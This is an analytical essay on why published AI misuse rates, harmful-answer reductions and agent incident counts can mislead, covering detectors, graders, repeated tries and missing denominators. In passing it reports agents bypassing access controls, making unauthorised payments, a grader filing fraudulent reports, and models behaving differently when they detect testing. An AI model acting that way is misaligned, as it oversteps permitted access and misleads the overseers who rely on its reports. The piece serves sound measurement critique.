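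A laboratory writes rules about what users may not do with its models, then uses software to search conversations for possible violations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists several tools, including classifiers, which are models that sort text or images into categories, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models with special instructions or extra training, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

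At OpenAI, trained staff read flagged conversations in context. They can dismiss a case, refer it for deeper investigation or ban the account. A laboratory calculates a rate by dividing the number of flagged or confirmed cases by its number of users, accounts, conversations or messages.

The choice of denominator can greatly change the rate. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations of ten messages, and one of them sends five rule-breaking messages in one conversation. The misuse rate is 0.1% of users, 0.01% of conversations or 0.005% of messages. A rate per message can also leave out violations because, as OpenAI notes, a message may look harmless until someone reads the rest of the conversation.

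The rules that define a violation can also change during a reporting period. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026, replacing the October 2025 version. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, so the report will span both versions. If the new version changed what counts as a violation, counts from before and after 20 November won't be comparable.

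### How a weaker detector lowers the count

The formula for the share of conversations that a detector flags uses sensitivity and specificity, as for a medical test:

Flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Take an invented service with a million conversations, of which 1,000 break the rules. The detector has a specificity of 99.95%, so it wrongly flags about 500 of the 999,000 harmless conversations. Its sensitivity is 80% at first. Then the laboratory switches to a cheaper detector, or users learn to disguise their requests, and sensitivity falls to 40%:

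| | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 800 | 400 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 500 | 500 |
| All flags | 1,300 | 900 |
| Violations missed | 200 | 600 |

The number of flags falls by 31%, even though users break the rules as often as before. The detector now misses three times as many violations.

Human review doesn't solve this. If reviewers correctly dismiss all 500 false alarms, the confirmed count falls from 800 to 400, an apparent reduction of 50%. Review makes each count more accurate, but the count then depends entirely on how many violations the software finds.

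By the same arithmetic, a laboratory that improves its detector makes its service appear more dangerous. Raising sensitivity from 40% to 80% would increase the flags by 44% and double the confirmed cases.

This example shows that a false improvement of this kind could happen, not that any laboratory has reported one. But outsiders can't rule one out without knowing the detector's sensitivity in both periods, which the laboratories' published counts don't include.

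### Working back to the true rate

A laboratory that knows its detector's error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate how much misuse there really is:

True rate = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first detector, this gives:

(0.0013 − 0.0005) ÷ (0.80 + 0.9995 − 1) = 0.001

That gives the correct answer of 1,000 violations per million conversations, but the laboratory has to keep its estimates of the error rates up to date. If it didn't notice that sensitivity had fallen to 40% and kept using 80%, it would estimate only 500 violations and conclude that misuse had halved.

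Specificity has to be known very precisely because harmless conversations outnumber violations by 999 to one. With 1,300 flags and a sensitivity of 80%, raising the assumed specificity from 99.9% to 100% would increase the estimated number of violations more than fourfold, from about 375 to about 1,625.

Reviewers can estimate the number of false alarms by reading a sample of flagged conversations. Missed violations are much harder to find because they are rare. The first detector misses 200 among 998,700 unflagged conversations, or about one in 5,000. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations at random and find two violations, the 95% range for sensitivity runs from about 53% to 97%. They would have to read about 480,000 unflagged conversations to estimate the number of missed violations to within 20%.

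Reviewers can save work by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the detector's threshold, where more of the missed violations should be. They can also plant test violations and count how many the detector catches. But planted violations may be easier to spot than those written by people trying to avoid detection, which would make the detector look better than it is, just as a medical test can look more accurate when it is tried on very sick patients.

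OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024 has a section on the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated moderation, but the section gives no error rate. It reports that a new moderation model scored 42% better than the old one in an internal test, on a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. Outsiders can't calculate either component from this relative improvement.

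### More coding, lower misuse rate

The overall rate can also fall because the service has attracted a different kind of traffic. Suppose 0.10% of consumer chats and 0.01% of coding tasks break the rules. Coding grows from 20% to 60% of traffic, while the number of consumer chats stays the same:

| | Misuse rate | Conversations before | Conversations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | 0.10% | 80 million | 80 million |
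| Coding tasks | 0.01% | 20 million | 120 million |
| Overall misuse rate | | 0.082% | 0.046% |
| Number of violations | | 82,000 | 92,000 |

The overall rate falls by 44%, though neither group's rate has changed, because the mix of the two groups has changed. The same effect produces Simpson's paradox. The number of violations rises by 12%, because the extra coding tasks include some misuse.

Counting messages instead of conversations could dilute the misuse rate further. A coding agent may exchange hundreds of messages with a model to finish one task, so coding could account for most messages even if it was a small share of conversations. These figures are also invented. A laboratory could rule out this effect by publishing separate rates for chats and coding.

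### Users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress. A person in distress isn't misusing anything, but the measurement problem is the same, and these estimates have denominators:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
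| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Even 0.15% of 900 million weekly users is 1.35 million people. In the suicide row, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The rows can't be added together because some users appear in more than one.

A weekly share also does not show how many people are affected over a longer period. The share over four weeks would be 0.15% if the same users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, but about 0.6% if they were different people each week.

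OpenAI acknowledges that its detector raises some false alarms, but it doesn't give the detector's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it corrected the estimates for errors. If the 0.07% for psychosis and mania is the share of users flagged, it is consistent with very different true rates. With a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.95%, the true rate would be 0.02%. With a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 99.99%, it would be 0.15%. Among 900 million users, those rates would be 180,000 and 1.35 million people.

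OpenAI acknowledges this weakness. It calls the figures an initial analysis and warns that small differences in measurement can change them significantly and that future figures may not be directly comparable. A later fall from 0.07% to 0.05%, for example, would be weak evidence that fewer users were in distress.

### Banned accounts

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is almost eight times as many as in the six months before. The series begins with Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025):

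| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic doesn't publish its total number of accounts with these ban counts, so outsiders can't calculate the ban rate. If the total also grew almost eightfold in early 2026, the ban rate stayed about the same.

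The bans aren't broken down by reason either, and some have nothing to do with harmful use. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban. One person may also open many accounts, and each one banned would count separately.

Anthropic's description of these bans became broader during the series. *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy, which contains the rules on harmful use. The January 2026 edition added violations of the terms of service and the supported regions policy. Anthropic may have started counting more kinds of ban, or it may have described the same count more fully. The change doesn't explain the jump to 11.4 million, because the description was the same in the last two periods.

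Appeals give some indication of how many bans were mistakes. The share of appeals that succeeded tripled in early 2026, possibly because the company was banning more people wrongly or reviewing appeals more leniently. If 10.6% of all bans were mistakes, the same share as were overturned among those appealed, the company wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. That estimate is probably too high, since people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. But counting only the 42,000 overturned bans probably gives too low a figure, because only about 3.5% of banned accounts appealed.

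OpenAI's figures for the European Union are hard to interpret for other reasons. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings to users as suspensions of service. It may also count several actions for one piece of content, such as removing the content and closing the account. A reader who assumed that every suspension was a ban would overestimate how many people had lost access.

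### Reports of child abuse material

Both companies report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation that passes the reports to the police. OpenAI made 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (Briefly). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026.

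Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reports rose 79-fold, while the number of images and other pieces of content in them rose 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. The two measures differ because a report can cover several pieces of content. OpenAI also says it may send more than one report about the same user or the same content.

Better detection may account for some of the rise. In April 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to scan all images and videos that users upload to its consumer services, so the first half of 2024 would include at most a few months of this scanning. The number of users and the ways to upload or create images may also have grown, and the published totals don't separate these causes.

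Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. Between the two periods, its description of its methods changed from hash-matching alone to hash-matching plus classifiers, which can find images that aren't yet in any database. Of the 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash-matching and only 2,018 from a classifier for new material. Even without that classifier, the count would have been far higher than a year earlier, although Anthropic had switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports. More users, more uploads or wider scanning could explain the rest of the increase.

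Counts of different kinds of misuse can also move in opposite directions. Between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, Anthropic's bans fell by 37%, while the amount of abuse material it reported rose by 46%. Whether the trend looks good or bad therefore depends on which count is used to measure misuse.

OpenAI's 2026 total is about eight times Anthropic's, but the totals don't account for the number of users, so ChatGPT's problem isn't necessarily eight times as large as Claude's. OpenAI's total works out to about 140 reports per million weekly users. Anthropic's rate would be the same if it had about 107 million weekly users, and lower if it had more.

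### One grave case counts as one

A single misuse rate gives every violation the same weight. Suppose a service has 1,000 violations one year, 10 of which help someone plan serious violence, and 700 the next year, 30 of which do. If traffic stays the same, the misuse rate falls by 30% while the most dangerous misuse triples.

OpenAI's threat reports on organised misuse, such as scams and covert propaganda, show how a count can hide severity. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a total of more than 40 networks since February 2024. The total can only rise, and it depends on how many networks OpenAI finds and decides to write about. The reports often describe "clusters" of accounts. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters that probably originated in China, but doesn't give the number of accounts in either. OpenAI placed this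 activity in Category One of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an influence operation spreads, because it had stayed on one platform and drawn little attention.

In October 2026 OpenAI reported on two more clusters, one from Russia and one from Iran. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI placed the Russian operation in Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. A count of clusters would be two for June and two for October, whatever their category.

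OpenAI refers its most serious cases to law enforcement, when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It made over 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that OpenAI didn't give a figure for an earlier quarter, the number of users or conversations, or how many referrals led to arrests. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company also left out how many chats it had ended and how many accounts it had banned or paused.

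OpenAI says the referrals help disrupt violent plots, and it links to two news stories as support. These examples don't establish how often a referral prevents violence. A rise in referrals next quarter could result from more threats, better detection or a lower threshold for contacting the police.

The number could also fall for a reason unrelated to violence. OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end chats in which a user fixates on hurting someone, and some of those users might then never write the message that would have led to a referral.

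### Traffic that the laboratory can't see

A laboratory can measure misuse only in conversations it can examine. Under some business customers' contracts, the laboratory doesn't keep their conversations. A classifier may still check a message as it arrives, but reviewers can't read the conversation later or run an improved detector on it.

Suppose a laboratory can examine 80% of its traffic and finds a misuse rate of 0.10%. The overall rate is 0.08% if the other 20% contains no misuse, and 0.18% if misuse is five times as common there. Business customers may well be more careful than the public, but a criminal would have a reason to prefer an account whose conversations the laboratory does not keep.

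Misuse of downloaded models is even harder for a laboratory to monitor, because anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, without sending the laboratory any messages. If half the people misusing a service switched to such a model, the service's misuse rate would roughly halve without any reduction in harm.

Some evidence suggests that organised groups use several models, but we don't know how much misuse has moved between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of their work. OpenAI also found that China's strategy for what it calls "cyber special operations" emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on local computers. The two clusters in the June report still used ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't establish why.

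### Why laboratories withhold detail

OpenAI says it has to balance safety against privacy, and it lists sophisticated attempts to evade its safeguards among the hard cases. Its June report suggests that the worry about evasion is justified, because one group the company banned had studied Facebook's recommendation and reporting systems, kept backup accounts and planned how to avoid detection. A list of the requests that ChatGPT's classifiers tend to miss would be very useful to such a group.

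The case for secrecy is weaker for aggregate figures. A scammer would learn almost nothing from the number of active accounts, or from the share of bans imposed for using Claude in an unsupported country. Whether to publish a detector's overall sensitivity is harder to decide, since a low figure might encourage people to attempt misuse. A laboratory could reduce that risk by publishing the figure late, or as a range across several kinds of misuse. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep some of these numbers private, and a low sensitivity would embarrass them.

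Privacy is a stronger objection to making the measurements. To measure sensitivity, reviewers would read 480,000 unflagged conversations, almost all of them private messages from people who had done nothing wrong. The laboratory could have another AI model do most of the reading, but it would then have to measure that model's mistakes as well.

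## Claims that harmful answers or incidents have fallen

A laboratory can write a set of difficult requests, give them to its old and new models, and count the harmful answers, without searching anyone's private conversations. It can then announce that "the new model produces 80% fewer harmful answers".

Because both models get the same requests, a change in users can't explain the difference. But even if neither model changes, the 80% can change with the choice of test requests, graders, model settings, and older baseline model, and with the number of times each model tries each request.

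### Nine results for one update

OpenAI measured its October 2025 update, the one behind the claim of 65% to 80% fewer undesired responses, in three ways. It estimated the change in production traffic, ran automated tests with more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses. The table gives the fall in undesired responses that OpenAI reported or that follows from its scores:

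| Area | Production traffic | Automated test | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 90% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 80% | 95% | 42% |

OpenAI's headline matches the first column. With the same data, it could have advertised a fall of 95% or admitted to one of 39%.

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns use the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline. A new model should normally show a larger improvement over an older baseline, but here the improvement over GPT-4o was smaller. GPT-4o may have handled these conversations better than the August model did. OpenAI published no clinicians' ratings of the August model, so the smaller improvement could also be due to the different graders.

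The production figure is the closest of the three to what users experienced, but the improvement is hard to credit to the new model alone. OpenAI had also begun sending some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and reminding people to take breaks. It attributes the fall in bad responses about self-harm to "additional safeguards" as well as the improved model. The distinction matters to a business that plans to use the same model in its own product without those safeguards, though not to someone asking whether ChatGPT got safer.

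### Requests that the old model got wrong

OpenAI's system card addendum, a technical document about the same update, has results for 13 kinds of disallowed content. The falls of 90% and 95% in the table above come from two of these tests, on mental health and emotional reliance. Both tests were new, and OpenAI ran them retrospectively on the August model.

The improvements on the 11 older tests were much smaller. The largest was a 58% fall in unacceptable responses about sexual exploitation. Unacceptable responses about extremism rose from 6.7% to 7.5%. The average failure rate across the 11 tests fell from 19.0% to 13.6%, a reduction of 29%. Adding the two new tests to the average raises the reduction to 52%.

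The update was aimed at mental health and emotional reliance, so larger gains there are unsurprising. But OpenAI built its tests around cases in which its existing models were "not yet giving ideal responses", which can exaggerate an improvement. Suppose two models each mishandle 100 of 1,000 requests, but mostly different ones. If the laboratory builds its test from the old model's 100 failures, and the new model mishandles only 10 of those, the new model will appear 90% safer, even though both mishandle the same number of the full 1,000.

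This is related to regression to the mean. Running the old model again, as OpenAI did, removes the failures that were bad luck on a single try, but not those that the old model makes every time and the new one happens not to make. A fairer test would also include requests that the new model got wrong, or a random sample of requests not chosen for their results.

OpenAI acknowledges that its tests are hard on purpose, and it has a good reason. If a model fails once in 10,000 ordinary conversations, a test of 1,000 such conversations will usually contain no failures, so the developer will learn nothing about where to improve.

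### Fewer answers of any kind

The October update did slightly worse on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions with short answers. OpenAI reports that the model hallucinated, or made up an answer, on 52% of the questions, up from 49%, and answered 44% correctly, down from 46%. The rise in hallucinations amounts to about 120 questions, which is probably more than chance. An announcement of "fewer harmful answers" usually covers only the harms that the update was meant to reduce.

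A model can also make fewer errors by answering less often. Declining half the questions at random would halve both its factual errors and its correct answers. OpenAI's two percentages add up to 95% for the August model and 96% for the October one, so both attempted nearly every question.

A model can also give fewer harmful answers simply by refusing more requests of every kind, and one that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. Suppose the old model answers 10% of harmful requests and refuses 2% of harmless ones, while the new model answers 1% and refuses 30%. The developer can truthfully claim 90% fewer harmful answers, although the new model refuses harmless requests 15 times as often. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that guards against this by scoring models on both refusing harmful requests and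 answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one that checks whether refusals hold up against common ways of getting around them.

### Changing the grader

Laboratories increasingly use one AI model to grade another, because people can't read every answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives rare evidence of how much the choice of grader matters. The benchmark, made at Google, has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Two AI models independently classified the same wrong answers. They agreed on the main cause of the error in 84% of cases, but one found hedging, such as expressions of doubt, in 19% of the failed cases and the other in 13%.

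If a developer had used the first grader last year and the second this year, it could have announced that hedging had fallen by almost a third, even though the answers had not changed. Judging whether an answer to a distressed person is harmful is more like judging hedging than like the simple task of checking whether a picture contains four mugs, so harm labels are likely to depend heavily on the grader.

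OpenAI's clinicians also disagreed with one another, reaching the same conclusion about a response only 71% to 77% of the time. If each clinician misjudged 15% of responses at random, two of them would agree about 75% of the time. If the true share of bad responses then fell from 50% to 10%, the formula used earlier for misuse detectors shows that these clinicians would report a fall from 50% to 22%, which is a reduction of 56% instead of 80%. Random disagreement could therefore partly explain why the clinicians found a smaller improvement than OpenAI's automated tests did.

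A grader can also be consistent and still favour the new model. OpenAI used the same written guides, which it calls taxonomies, to teach the model how to respond and to track its performance, so the new model was trained towards the standard used to measure it. This is sensible if the guides are right, but a high score then shows that the model learned the guides, and somebody else has to check that following them helps people. The clinicians are only a partial check because they came from a group that had supported the same project, including by writing ideal responses.

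Automated graders sometimes miss serious misbehaviour. In one case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the automated grader of the agent's research task didn't consistently treat this as a problem, and marked some of the responses correct. In another case, the grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings.

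### One try or sixteen

*Humanity's First Exam* mainly measures how consistently models succeed. Kelly and colleagues arranged the questions in 136 families, each with four versions of the same task, and ran every question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But when a model had to be right on four tries at each of the four versions, 16 answers in all, the same five succeeded on an average of 86% of families.

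The number of tries can also change how much better a new model looks than an old one. The next table uses the published scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra:

| What counts as a failure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on one try | 3.2% | 2.2% | 31% fewer |
| Wrong on all four tries | 2.0% | 2.1% | 5% more |
| Wrong at least once in four tries | 5.1% | 2.5% | 51% fewer |
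| Wrong at least once in 16 tries, across four versions | 16.6% | 7.6% | 54% fewer |

The first two differences are small enough to be due to chance. The other two suggest that the newer model had become more consistent. There are about as many questions that it fails on every attempt as there were for its predecessor, but it has largely stopped failing questions that it gets right on other attempts.

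All these scores come from the highest reasoning setting, at which a model does the most reasoning before it answers. At the low setting, GPT-6 Astra's score on the hardest measure drops by 2.5 points, while GPT-6.2 Astra's drops by 18 to 20. The older model then fails about 19% of the families and the newer one roughly 27%. So the newer model has 54% fewer failures than the older one at the highest setting, but about 40% more at the low setting. A company that tests at the highest setting and sells a cheaper, faster service at a lower one could publish an improvement that its customers don't get.

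Kelly and colleagues tested accuracy on elementary questions, not safety. But repeated tries matter at least as much for safety, because someone who wants a harmful answer needs to succeed only once. Suppose an update lowers the chance of a harmful answer from 1% to 0.35%, a fall of 65%. If every try is independent, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of success with the old model and 30% with the new one, a fall of 53%. For someone who asks 1,000 times, the chance falls from almost 100% to 97%.

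Tries aren't fully independent. If a model always refuses a particular request, repeating it won't produce a harmful answer. Rewording it might, since the models in *Humanity's First Exam* often failed one version of a task and got the other three versions in its family right every time. Among the 12 best models, this happened in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure. A safety test with only one wording of each request could easily miss a wording that gets a harmful answer.

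A score of zero, such as GPT-6 Astra's in OpenAI's test of whether models exceed their authorised target, should also be reported with the number of runs. By the rule of three, zero failures in 100 runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. That would still be a large improvement over the older model's 48%, but a company running a million such tasks could expect anywhere from no failures to about 30,000.

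### From the test to ordinary use

A model can improve greatly on hard cases while getting worse elsewhere. Suppose one request in 1,000 resembles those in the test. The old model gives harmful answers to 50% of these and to 0.1% of all other requests, while the new model does so for 10% and 0.2%. The new model gives 80% fewer harmful answers on the test, but over 100,000 real requests the total rises from about 150 to about 210, because ordinary requests are so much more common. There's no evidence that this happened with OpenAI's update, whose estimated improvement in production traffic was also large, but the possibility is a reason to want such an estimate alongside the test.

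Failure rates can also depend on the length of the conversation. In an update on its election safeguards, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time on one test, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8% of the time. In simulated conversations with several steps, where the user tried to run a campaign of fake personas and fabricated content, the figures were 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet. Sonnet's failure rate was 50 times as high in the second test. The tests covered different requests, so the number of turns may not be the only reason.

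Small error rates also add up over a conversation. A model with a 0.5% chance of a bad response at each turn would get through 100 turns without one only 61% of the time. OpenAI made a separate set of difficult long conversations for its October update and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on them. In May 2026, OpenAI still described recognizing risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signs may be scattered across ordinary-looking messages.

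Tests miss some failures because nobody thought to check for them. OpenAI has tried to find these failures by having AI models read real conversations and look for subtle signs in users' reactions that a response didn't help them. This method can cover situations that test writers didn't expect, but it would probably miss harmful responses that users like, such as flattery or useful instructions for a crime.

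Models may also detect that they are being tested. In OpenAI's standard tests, GPT-5 predicted this about 10% of the time and GPT-5.1 about 4% of the time. Suppose the old and new versions of a model both give harmful answers to 10% of requests in ordinary use, but to none when they detect a test. If the old version detects a tenth of the tests and the new version detects half, the measured rate drops from 9% to 5%. The developer could report a 44% improvement even though the rate in ordinary use is still 10%.

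Models can also behave worse when they believe they are being tested. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In such cases, a test could overstate how often a model would do harm in ordinary work.

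### The election-answer test

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, tested seven AI services on questions that voters were likely to ask. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that researchers took the wording directly from Google's autocomplete suggestions. They had collected more than 150,000 answers by late October. The results are probably closer to what an ordinary voter would see than results from a laboratory's set of difficult cases.

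In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or out of date. About a third of Claude's answers had such errors, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic's near-perfect score on its own election test is consistent with these results, because a response can be appropriate under Anthropic's policies and still give the wrong deadline.

Even within this one study, the error rate depends on the definition:

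| What counts as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Outdated or inaccurate fact, voting logistics | 13.9% |
| Could mislead a voter, voting logistics | 5.9% |
| Clear factual error, all questions | 5.1% |
| Clear error or misleading claim, all questions | 10.9% |

A developer that used the first definition before an update and the second one after it could report 58% fewer bad answers with no change in its product. The test set matters just as much. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates as high as 48%. A whole guide contains many facts, so it has more room for mistakes than the answer to one question.

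The nonprofit's results also show why refusals need a separate count. When researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of attempts produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. If those attempts didn't count as errors, a service could look more accurate in Spanish by answering fewer questions, even though a refusal doesn't help a voter who needs to know where to vote.

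Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude, and said that some of its safeguards may have been inactive there. That is plausible, because Anthropic's election update mentions extra monitoring and a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) that it adds when it deploys a model. But NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) that the nonprofit had found comparable results on the web interface. If so, the missing safeguards can't explain much of Claude's error rate.

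Meta made a similar objection to an earlier test. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* quotes its reply that Llama 2 was a model for developers, not the one the public would use to ask about elections. Meta said that its public chatbot, given the same prompts, mostly directed people to state election authorities. This is a fair point about the public's experience, but the developer version is also a product, and people who use it through other companies' apps may not know which safeguards are on. The solution is to test both versions and state which one a percentage refers to. The same standard should apply when a laboratory tests a model with safeguards that its business customers won't have.

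### Nineteen incidents, and no denominator

Some safety claims are based on incidents instead of tests. After a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI started a public page of cases in which its agents had misbehaved. By 16 October the page had 19 cases, dating from January to 6 October, with most from May or June. If the next year's total were ten, OpenAI could say that incidents had almost halved.

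A reader couldn't tell from those two numbers whether OpenAI's agents had become safer. The count doesn't account for exposure, such as the number of agent runs or the hours agents worked. If there were five times as many runs in the second year, ten incidents would mean a fall of about 90% per run. If there were half as many, the rate would have risen slightly.

The public figures on OpenAI's activity are poor denominators for an incident rate. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the company's monitoring system had analysed tens of millions of interactions with internal coding agents in the five months to March 2026. Dividing the 19 incidents by 20 million would give about one per million interactions, but most of the 19 happened later, and some came from a different kind of work. *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls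 Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) reports that the six cases disclosed in September arose during training and evaluation and involved unreleased models. ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are an even worse denominator, since none of them was using those models.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI acknowledged it hadn't publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German programmers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI calls this "the wiki incident", but someone listing incidents could reasonably count it as one, as one per agent, or as 17,000.

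Incidents also vary in severity, so a total that counts minor and critical ones equally could fall while the harm increases. In early October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would disclose more incidents but that none was as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). OpenAI marked two of the four cases it added the following week as "critical".

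Anthropic's disclosures don't provide a useful comparison. The four break-ins it disclosed between July and September 2026 all happened during cybersecurity tests, and it left out a separate case that British government testers had reported. In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* added unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. OpenAI's 19 cases include hidden errors, misused credentials and an unauthorised payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet. Saying that OpenAI had 19 incidents and Anthropic four would compare what the companies chose to publish as much as how their models behaved, since a laboratory that discloses nothing has a count of zero.

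### When better monitoring raises the count

OpenAI often found its incidents late. All four cases it added in mid-October had happened in June, and it didn't learn of three of them until August or September. Any count for recent months is therefore incomplete and can look like an improvement.

Suppose a laboratory's agents cause ten incidents every month. The laboratory finds three of each month's incidents in the same month, three more the next month and another three the month after that. On 1 October it will know of nine incidents from July, six from August and three from September. A chart would show incidents falling by two thirds from July to September, although the actual number had stayed the same. The OpenAI cases cluster in May and June. Incidents may really have declined afterwards, but some later ones may also be undiscovered. One way to allow for this is to compare months after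 equal delays, for example by counting only the incidents found within 60 days.

Wider monitoring, by contrast, pushes the count up. After these incidents, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and to all its evaluations. A hypothetical laboratory monitors 40% of its agents' work and catches every incident there. Its agents cause 50 incidents in a quarter, so it finds 20. The next quarter it monitors everything, and better safeguards cut the true number to 30. The count rises by half, from 20 to 30, even though incidents have fallen by 40%.

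Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, found gaps in what OpenAI was monitoring in the summer of 2026. Closing such gaps should reveal incidents that would have been missed, so a rise in the incident count soon afterwards would be weak evidence of worse behaviour.

Disclosure rules have a similar effect. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes OpenAI as writing in September that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the six cases published that month were the first under the company's new framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that OpenAI was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally. Both changes should lead to more reported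 cases, so the totals before and after September aren't comparable.

If readers treat every rise in reported incidents as a failure, a laboratory has a reason to look less carefully and publish less. It could partly avoid this by reporting how much of its agents' work it monitored in each period, when each incident happened, and when it found out.

Incidents can also fall because agents have fewer opportunities to cause them. OpenAI has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations in October. Both measures should reduce break-ins and unwanted posts on real websites, which protects the people who run those sites. But a drop in incidents wouldn't mean that the models had become less likely to misbehave if a customer connected them to the internet.

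## What independent verification would require

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a reported fall in incidents is real. How much they can check depends on what the developer releases and how much work they can do themselves:

| Check | What the checker needs | Faults it can find | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the method | A full description of the definitions and baseline | Mismatched definitions, an unsuitable baseline | Wrong numbers |
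| Recomputing the result | The developer's counts and exposure | Bad arithmetic, a result that depends on one choice | Events the developer misclassified or left out |
| Recounting the events | The original record of each event | Misclassified events | Events nobody recorded |
| Collecting separate evidence | New tests or somebody else's records | Events missing from the developer's records | Rare failures, if the new sample is small |

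Tesla's description of its method shows that it compares airbag crashes with tow-away crashes, but readers couldn't tell how much this mattered until researchers at the University of Michigan recalculated the comparison. Waymo makes recalculation easy by publishing its miles and crash report numbers. It also notes that its methods have passed peer review, but peer reviewers mostly read the method and seldom recount the crashes.

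### IIHS recounts Waymo's crashes

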